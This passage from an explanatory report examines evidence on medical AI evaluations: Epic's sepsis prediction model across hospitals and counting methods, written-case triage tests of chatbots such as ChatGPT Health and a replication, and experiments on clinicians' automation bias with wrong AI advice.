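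The 60% sensitivity excludes the cases in the last column, which had no blood count in the first hour. Counting them all as missed would lower sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. The loss to patients is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since the case definition depends on clinicians' orders and staff had probably recognised many of these cases without help.

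Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. At the same 60% sensitivity, version 1's PPV was 7% to 14% and version 2's was 13% to 26%, so staff would assess roughly four to eight flagged patients for each case of sepsis instead of seven to 14. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy (AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

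The new software explains at most part of the rise from the AUROC of 0.63 in 2021, though, because version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the patients in the 2026 study. The 2021 study covered admitted patients, while the 2026 study included many people who visited the emergency department and went home, and these patients are often easy to tell apart from those with sepsis.

### Emergency visits, wards and intensive care

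The effect of including emergency visits is clear in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 visits and stays at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US. The overall AUROC was 0.89. These are the results for three groups of patients:

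| Group | Patients | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the emergency department and not admitted | 135,163 | 374 | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 4,328 | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 919 | 0.80 |

Three-quarters of the sepsis cases were in the second group, where the AUROC was only 0.75. The overall figure is higher because just over half of the pairs that AUROC compares match a septic patient admitted from the emergency department with a patient who went home, and the model usually ranks those pairs correctly. A ward doctor, however, needs the model to distinguish between admitted patients.

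The researchers also checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, and grouped the results by where the patient was at the time. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to the similarity among very ill patients, most of whom already have abnormal pulses, blood pressures and test results.

This may also partly explain the differences between the four health systems. Half of all patients left within about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROCs were highest, while the typical stay at Michigan and in Oregon was about a day. A hospital comparing itself with published figures should therefore check what share of the study's patients went home from the emergency department.

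### One score per stay or one per hour

In a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues tested how much the unit of counting matters. They ran the standard, untuned version 2 silently during 31,951 visits and stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point.

The patient-level evaluation used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest score in the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When an alert preceded sepsis, it typically did so by two hours.

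The prediction-level evaluation followed the stay as it unfolded:

1. Two hours after the patient arrived, the researchers took the highest score so far.
2. They checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.
3. They repeated this every hour, each time using the highest score from the previous two hours.
4. They calculated the AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

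With the same patients and software, the AUROC was now 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Tuttle's group argue that the patient-level figure is biased upwards. An evaluator can select the eight hours before sepsis only after learning when it began, which a nurse doesn't know in advance. If a septic patient had false alerts two days earlier, the patient-level method doesn't count them. Patients without sepsis typically left after less than five hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alert. At Michigan, where the study of version 1 covered only admitted patients, long stays had the opposite effect. The bias can therefore go in either direction, depending on which patients are tested.

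The drop was smaller at other hospitals. In the four-system study, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.92 per patient to 0.75–0.86 per prediction when the researchers looked four hours ahead. At Mass General Brigham, it fell from 0.89 to 0.84 when they looked eight hours ahead. Local training may explain some of the difference from Tufts, and the averaging probably matters too. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so a model can do well across all predictions partly by giving higher scores early in a stay. This doesn't help when evaluators compare patients only within the same hour. The 0.62 comes from a single health system, in a study that has not been peer reviewed, so it is better evidence that the AUROC drops than of how far it drops.

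The right way to count depends on how the hospital uses the alert. If a nurse must go to the bedside at once, the hospital needs to know how often sepsis follows within hours. In the four-system study, staff would have responded to 24 to 69 alerts for each one that sepsis followed within four hours. If an alert only puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the relevant figure was four to eight. The larger numbers can overstate the work, because they include repeated high scores from the same patient, and a nurse who has just examined that patient may not need to do so again.

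### Muting the wrong alerts

Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that mutes further alerts for eight hours after the first. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of those that remained were false. The researchers recommend that hospitals use a rule like this. At Tufts, the same eight-hour rule reduced the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

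A hypothetical patient's score passes the alert threshold at 07:00 because she is in pain and her pulse is fast. A nurse finds no infection and dismisses the alert, and the system mutes further alerts until 15:00. At 11:00 her score rises sharply because she now has an infection, but no alert appears. The nurse receives the next alert at 15:00, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 15:15, so the nurse has 15 minutes' warning instead of more than four hours. A patient-level evaluation would still count her as a success because her score was high in the eight hours before sepsis.

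Tuttle and colleagues think that patients who later develop sepsis are more likely than others to have early false alerts, so muting would do more damage than if it affected ill and healthy patients equally. Suppose 30% of patients about to develop sepsis have had an alert in the previous eight hours, compared with 5% of other patients. Muting would then be six times as likely to silence the alert for a patient who needs one as for a patient who doesn't.

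A silent test cannot measure how much harm this would do. The nurse who dismissed the alert at 07:00 might have watched the patient more closely and noticed the infection without a second alert. A hospital could also mute repeat alerts unless the score rises by a large amount, but neither team tested such a rule.

### Young patients below the threshold

At Tufts, the model ranked young patients well but missed most of their sepsis. These are the patient-level results by age at the shared threshold of 25:

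| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

As in the beta-blocker example, the AUROCs do not show the problem. The model missed 35 of the 54 cases in the youngest group. With so few cases, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, but its whole 95% confidence interval (about 24% to 49%) is below the sensitivity in the oldest group. Sensitivity varied much less between racial groups, from 57% to 63%.

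By contrast, the oldest patients accounted for about a quarter of the stays but roughly 2,300 of the 3,800 false alerts. A nurse on a ward for older people would see many more false alerts than the hospital average, and might stop responding to alerts.

A lower threshold for young patients would catch more of their cases. The increase in false alerts seems acceptable, since 150 more among the 7,647 young patients would still leave specificity at about 97%. The higher PPV in this group also suggests that the current threshold is stricter for them than for older people. But the results don't show how many cases the extra alerts would find, and a hospital would need to check that on its own patients.

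Wong and colleagues audited version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they linked to the sepsis rate. They reported each group's sepsis rate, typical scores and AUROC, but not its sensitivity at the alert threshold, so their audit could not have measured a gap like the one at Tufts.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers rely on rules applied to the record. Dutta and colleagues compared the same model's scores with three such rules:

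| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The hospitals had used the Sepsis-3 definition to train the model. SEP-1 combines signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, with organ failure. The Adult Sepsis Event requires organ failure and several days of antibiotics, so it leaves out many patients whose doctors soon ruled out an infection.

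The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, but the PPV was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because that definition classifies more than twice as many patients as septic. The typical warning time also varied, from 1.4 hours for the Adult Sepsis Event to 4.5 hours for SEP-1. A vendor could therefore choose the definition that best supports its claim. Studies that name the same definition may also apply it differently. At Tufts, the researchers measured organ failure with a short bedside score, while the four-system study used a longer one that includes laboratory results.

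The definition also affects the test for label leakage. With Sepsis-3, the AUROC at Mass General Brigham did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic order or blood culture, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Dutta's group conclude that performance did not decline significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the lactate result suggests that some of version 2's accuracy still comes from scores recorded after a clinician has become suspicious.

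### Other sepsis models at new hospitals

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers an alert for nurses in two children's emergency departments. The researchers counted alerts as staff would see them, taking into account the alert threshold and when each alert appeared. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported, as Epic's had. About three in 1,000 visits involved sepsis, which makes a high positive predictive value (PPV) hard to achieve.

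Sepsis Watch, which Duke Health developed, shows that a sepsis model can perform well in another health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites.

The contrast with version 1 of Epic's model is smaller than it appears, because version 1 was tested on admitted patients. In emergency departments, version 2 also had an AUROC of about 0.90. Sepsis Watch produced false alerts too. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.18 to 0.25, compared with 0.24 for version 2 at Mass General Brigham.

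### Local tuning as a remedy

Tuning can mean two things. A hospital can choose its own threshold, or it can retrain the model on its own records.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but misses more sepsis cases. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted from the emergency department. At 18, the alert would catch 69% of sepsis cases in the emergency group, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 19.5%, but it would flag 36% of all patients in that group. The PPV never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of about 60% might reasonably balance alert fatigue against better decisions.

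A threshold can also go out of date. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from version 1 rose sharply when the pandemic began, even though hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling surgeries.

Retraining could improve the ranking itself, but the evidence is indirect. All four systems in the 2026 study had retrained the model, so Wong and colleagues say they can't tell how it would have performed without retraining. Their comparison with version 1 doesn't isolate the effect of retraining either, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis. The untuned version at Tufts had a patient-level AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the retrained versions. Its prediction-level AUROC was much lower than theirs, but the researchers had calculated it differently. A hospital could test whether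 retraining helps by running both versions silently on the same patients.

Retraining also takes a lot of data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits and stays, which it collected in five months. A hospital with 25,000 a year would need ten years to collect as many, and its patients and treatments would change in the meantime. Retraining doesn't guarantee consistent results either. Michigan's PPV was still 13% after retraining, half of Oregon's.

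### Effects on patients

Most of these studies measured predictions, not health. The few comparisons of care with and without a sepsis model give mixed results.

The most favourable evidence for Epic's model comes from a randomised test of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department, where clinicians and pharmacists received the alerts. According to MetroHealth, patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* also reports less time in hospital. Days alive and out of hospital combines survival with length of stay, so an improvement does not by itself show that fewer patients died. The pharmacists may have contributed to the faster treatment, and a hospital that buys only the software might not get the same result.

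In a before-and-after study that Dutta and colleagues discuss, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert began. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and because staff looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases. The death rate among recorded cases can then fall even if care doesn't improve. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, and the hospital then records 50 more patients with milder cases who all survive, the rate falls from 20% to 13%. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a sample of 11,500 patients in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. That association is open to the same doubt unless the groups were otherwise alike.

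A smaller study of more than 200 emergency patients with sepsis found less benefit. The Hospitalist (2022) reports that Epic's model made little difference to how soon they received antibiotics.

In the children's emergency departments, the average time to the first dose of fluids fell by 17 minutes after the alert began. The time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance. The share of visits recorded as sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%, so the later group may have included milder cases.

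The two large studies from 2026 do not compare patient outcomes for version 2 of Epic's model. Both research teams say its effect on patients still needs study.

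## Written-case tests of medical language models

Outside researchers mainly use invented patients to test chatbots that advise the public, because they usually have no record of what users typed or what turned out to be wrong with them. By contrast, Epic's sepsis model takes its inputs from the hospital record, so researchers can test it on past patients.

### How the tests work

Researchers score the model's reply to each case against an answer that clinicians have agreed on, usually with the help of published guidelines. To test the effect of one detail, such as the patient's sex, they make copies of a case that differ only in that detail and send each copy to the model in a new conversation. Any consistent difference between the replies must then be due to that detail, whereas confounding complicates audits of patient records. A single different reply proves little, because a language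 model can give different replies to the same text.

Using several versions of the same case can also make a test look larger than it is. For example, 16 versions of one asthma case produce 16 replies but test the model on only one asthma attack.

### ChatGPT Health in January 2026

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a test of OpenAI's product by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. They ran the test between 9 and 11 January, days after the product's launch, when it used a version of the gpt-5-mini model. The 60 cases mentioned earlier came from 30 scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood results.

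Three doctors independently assigned each case to one of four levels of urgency. Half the cases had one correct level, and the other half were borderline, with two neighbouring levels that the doctors considered acceptable. The 16 copies of each case covered every combination of four details: the patient's race (black or white), the patient's sex, whether someone else had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as a lack of transport. The prompt required the product to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first.

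These are the results for the clear cases:

| Correct advice | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Overall, 66% of these replies were correct. With the same accuracy at each level, that figure could have been anywhere from 35% to 93%, depending on the mix of cases the researchers chose to write.

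The 52% in the last row is 33 errors in 64 replies, which came from four cases covering only two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. The product's explanations sometimes mentioned the danger and then played it down. One reply mentioned that the asthma patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of poor breathing, but described the fact that the patient could speak in full sentences as reassuring.

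According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer was concerned that such a major claim rested on so few emergencies. The researchers then tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health gave the correct advice in all 128 replies. Adding these to the original 64 would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers selected, so neither estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general.

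*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* also found good results on textbook emergencies. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sent all five cases to hospital, including sepsis and a blood clot in the lung. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line, missed one, referring a patient with acute glaucoma, which can quickly cause blindness, for a call from a nurse.

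Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the product was bad at judging asthma. Testing the product on more illnesses that worsen gradually would help distinguish the two explanations.

The error rate also depends on which cases the doctors classed as clear and which as borderline. For suspected appendicitis, they accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, but for the asthma attack they accepted only the emergency department. Advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours therefore counted as a missed emergency only for the asthma patient. In borderline cases where both levels were acceptable, the product recommended the less urgent one 73% of the time.

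The product gave overly urgent advice to 95% of patients who could safely stay at home when it lacked their test results, compared with 34% when it had them. It always told a patient with a sore throat and a negative strep test to stay at home, but usually told the same patient to see a doctor when the test result was missing. Most people at home have no such results to type in. Results did not help in the emergency cases, where the product under-triaged 56% with them and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

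### Suicide warnings

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the case described only symptoms, and in none when it included normal blood results. The researchers then added five scenarios to the original two, for a total of 224 replies.

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, describes the banners as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The supplementary results support the weaker conclusion that the banners appeared erratically. They appeared in 16 of 96 replies to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 23 of 96 replies to those with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 replies to a patient with passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. Almost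 all the banners came from two of the seven scenarios. The pattern is still dangerous, because most replies to patients with a method in mind did not include the banner.

### The replication

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the 52% was due to the test's format. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

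In one experiment, they gave five models the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. The case was a new one, which they had written with the help of language models. The table shows how often each model advised emergency care:

| Model | Choosing a letter | Answering in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
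| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Changing the answer format therefore moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0% to 100%, but made no difference to either Claude model.

The researchers then tested six models on the reference version of each of the 60 original cases, in which the patient is a white man, nobody has commented on his symptoms and he has no obstacle to care. The models were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also rewrote each case in the style of a patient's message without adding or removing any facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the sense of urgency.

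| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here, free text made the models look worse on emergencies, the opposite of its effect in the asthma experiment. The overall score varied by less than six percentage points across the four formats, but the under-triage rate for emergencies tripled. Judging by the overall score alone, an evaluator would have concluded that the format hardly mattered.

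The free-text errors were also less serious than the 50% suggests. In a typical reply to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the model advised checking glucose and ketones at once, getting seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two language models then converted each reply to one of the four letters. They had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, and the four-level scale has no category for same-day care, so they recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours".

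Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text replies made their advice about emergency care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. In ordinary use the patient could answer, but the test ended after one message, so it did not show what the models would have advised next.

### What each test supports

The original test is good evidence about one product in one week with one prompt. Under those conditions, ChatGPT Health repeatedly chose a letter that would have delayed care for a patient with worsening asthma. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product, so their replication cannot overturn this finding. It does show that 52% is not a general rate for medical chatbots, since the rate for the same six models ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format.

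Fraile Navarro's group also looked up ChatGPT Health's original replies to the 60 reference cases. It gave acceptable advice in 80% of them, about the same rate as the six models. This is consistent with the 52% figure, which covers only emergencies. In the original test, about 81% of all 960 replies were acceptable, because most cases were not emergencies and half had two acceptable answers.

In the reference versions, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies. That 25% is not a better estimate than 52%, because it rests on only four replies and some luck. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma case without test results in 15 of its 16 versions, and the reference version was the one it got right.

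Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that the models wrote a new reply in each format, so a difference between formats could reflect a change in the advice, the scoring, or both. An earlier version of their paper attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability". The current title reads "not only model capability", and the researchers have withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation rescues the models' performance.

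The two teams also disagree about the correct answer for the asthma patient. In every format, the six models usually under-triaged the version without test results, as ChatGPT Health had. Three doctors, using asthma guidelines, had judged that this patient needed the emergency department. The doctor who reviewed a sample of the models' replies in the replication thought an appointment within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate. One doctor's opinion is not enough to overrule the guidelines, but part of the measured error rate may be disagreement between clinicians.

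Ramaswamy's team had answered some of these objections before publication. When a reviewer asked them to let the product reply freely, they kept the fixed format because it made the scoring reproducible, but added to the paper that this format might miss more hedged advice. They also argued that their tidy cases were a best-case test, since real users give less complete information. The replication tested only the effect of wording, because the rewritten messages kept every fact. Patient-style wording lowered the score slightly when models answered freely and raised it slightly when they chose a letter. People asking about their own symptoms often leave facts out, which could have a much larger effect.

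The original researchers do not appear to have published a response to the replication. According to Pulse, a news publication for British doctors, OpenAI responded to the original test by saying that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

### Comments from friends and the patient's identity

In the *Nature Medicine* test, the comments from other people were either falsely reassuring, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, or falsely alarming. In borderline cases, the advice shifted from its usual level in 3% of replies without a comment (8 of 240) and 13% of replies with one (32 of 240), which is good evidence that an irrelevant remark can change the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the evidence that a remark usually has this effect is weak,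 because only 21 of the 40 shifts were in that direction and the 40 include the eight that happened without a comment.

Most of the changed advice was still acceptable. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was 13% with a comment and 18% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Comments had a much larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in the replication. Fraile Navarro's group gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of each of the two emergencies without test results. GPT-5.2 always advised the emergency department. Claude Opus 4.6 gave that advice for the patient with ketoacidosis in all eight replies when the case included no comment, but in only one of eight when it included one. For the asthma patient, the figures were five of eight without a comment and two of eight with one. These were clear cases, in which the original test had found no such effect on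 ChatGPT Health. A result for one model may therefore not apply to another, even when the cases and the prompt are the same.

The evidence on race and sex is less certain. In the clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged black patients in 17% of replies and white patients in 14%. The data are compatible with anything from an 8-point disadvantage for white patients to a 14-point disadvantage for black patients. The prompt mentioned race only when the patient was black, so the test compared black patients with patients whose race was unstated.

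Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, which found that a patient's stated race or sex changed the recommendations of general-purpose models. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protections against bias to ChatGPT Health, but their result is too imprecise to show that any such protection works.

The user's phrasing can also affect language models' answers about preventive care. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared models' answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on measures such as screening. Agreement varied with the prompting and was much higher in newer models. Most departures occurred because the models avoided definite statements. As with the conditional triage advice, a test that accepts only a definite answer will count this caution as an error.

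Extra instructions do not reliably solve the problem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave models a long instruction to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon the patient needed care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable advice in 90% of the 60 cases, up from 87% when it only chose a letter, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82% to 67%. The researchers ran the new instruction only once per case, so the small gain may be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain the larger fall.

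### Unnecessary tests and treatment

A chatbot can also harm patients by recommending care they do not need. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Clalit Health Services in Israel examined this in a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UA.News' *Study in Israel*, they took 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against low-value care, and for each wrote ten cases in which a test or treatment was unnecessary and five in which it was justified. For example, a young man with back pain after moving furniture does not need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may need one.

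Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered the 225 cases three times each, giving 4,050 replies. The models recommended care in 5.4% of replies to cases where it was unnecessary, and advised against it in 0.6% of replies to cases where it was justified.

Two topics accounted for 128 of the roughly 146 unnecessary recommendations in the whole test. In cases where the care was unnecessary, the models supported an ultrasound of small thyroid nodules in 77 of 180 replies (42.8%) and an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) in 51 of 180 (28.3%). Each set of 180 replies came from six models answering ten cases three times. On the other 13 topics, the rate of unnecessary recommendations was below 1%.

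The thyroid result, like the asthma one, partly reflects disagreement about the correct answer. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give different advice about ultrasound for small nodules. A model's recommendation to scan may match one set of guidelines while the researchers score it by the other. The scan may still lead to the patient having further tests for a harmless lump.

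The models also differed widely from one another. The Russian-language article *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* cites Guy Laban, one of the researchers, as saying that in the disputed cases one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another recommended it 80% of the time. Most people consult one chatbot, so the average over six is a poor predictor of the advice they will receive. Neither press account names the model versions, so readers cannot tell from them whether the companies have since replaced the worst one.

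Another AI system scored the replies, then doctors checked the results and examined disputed cases. The researchers tested the models only in English and with single messages. They did not test whether a model would still advise against a scan if a worried patient insisted, but they plan to study this next.

### Newer models and other illnesses

Researchers have tested some later models on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, with 150 replies from each of three models. One-third of the replies concerned high-risk cases:

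| Model | Under-triage, all replies | Under-triage, high-risk replies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% (7 of 150) | 8% (4 of 50) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% (14 of 150) | 16% (8 of 50) |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% (20 of 150) | 22% (11 of 50) |

All three models did worse on the high-risk cases than they did overall. The rates are well below 52%, but the cases and scoring were different, so the comparison does not show that newer models are safer. Researchers would have to give old and new models the same cases in the same format to show that. Mount Sinai says its team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

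The mix of cases in a test can also inflate a model's accuracy. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models had an overall accuracy of 89% on 50 cases, half of which were emergencies. The models recognised most emergencies but often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Their overall accuracy would have been lower if emergencies had made up a smaller share of the cases.

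A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to which replies are wrong. The *Peer Review File* for the ChatGPT Health test reports an average confidence of 79% for correct replies and 76% for incorrect ones. Among replies to the same case, the researchers found no clear link between confidence and accuracy. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each chatbot on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 replies and reported high confidence in all 23.

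## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

To measure automation bias, researchers knowingly give clinicians wrong advice and count how often the final decision is also wrong. This gives an estimate of *w*, the rate of accepting wrong advice in the team-error formula.

Wrong output can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy for a healthy woman because the software marked her mammogram. In an error of omission, the clinician overlooks a disease that the software did not flag.

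### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Clinicians use the category to help decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

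| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test using only correct suggestions would have shown little difference between beginners and experts. The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, still gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made the image seem more worrying than it was. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for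 the very experienced.

The fall in accuracy from about 80% to 20% probably overstates the effect of the advice. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. If those images were harder than the rest, and inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of them correctly unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points instead of 60.

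A wrong category also doesn't always lead to wrong care. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both describe a benign result. A later simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, therefore counted a rating as correct if it fell in the right group (benign, intermediate or malignant).

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14,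 and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Harder cases cannot explain the difference, because the same people read the same scans both times. However, each set of 30 readings came from only a few people.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham studied errors of omission in an experiment published in July 2026 (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*). Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and gives each a score. Cameras tracked their eye movements.

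AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. The tool had marked 26 cancers, missed 14, put false marks on 14 healthy cases and correctly cleared six others. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

On the 14 healthy cases with false marks, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the tool, so false marks did not have the effect that wrong suggestions had in Cologne. For one healthy woman, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, but only two did so when they saw the tool's marks, which had scores of 35% and 10%. The readers may have taken the low scores as a sign that the woman was probably healthy.

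Another explanation is that the readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round, whatever the tool showed. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. The researchers could rule this out by having half the readers start with AI, or by showing that sensitivity did not fall on the 26 cancers the tool had marked.

The eye-tracking results are consistent with readers searching less thoroughly when they used AI, but the changes were small. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Each fixation lasted an average of 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it. Readers still looked at the images, so some may have looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless.

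Experience seems to protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. Very experienced readers ignored the false aneurysms, but the experienced screening readers still missed many more of the unmarked cancers. One possible reason is that readers can check the spot where a false mark appears, but have nothing to show them where to look when a mark is missing.

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

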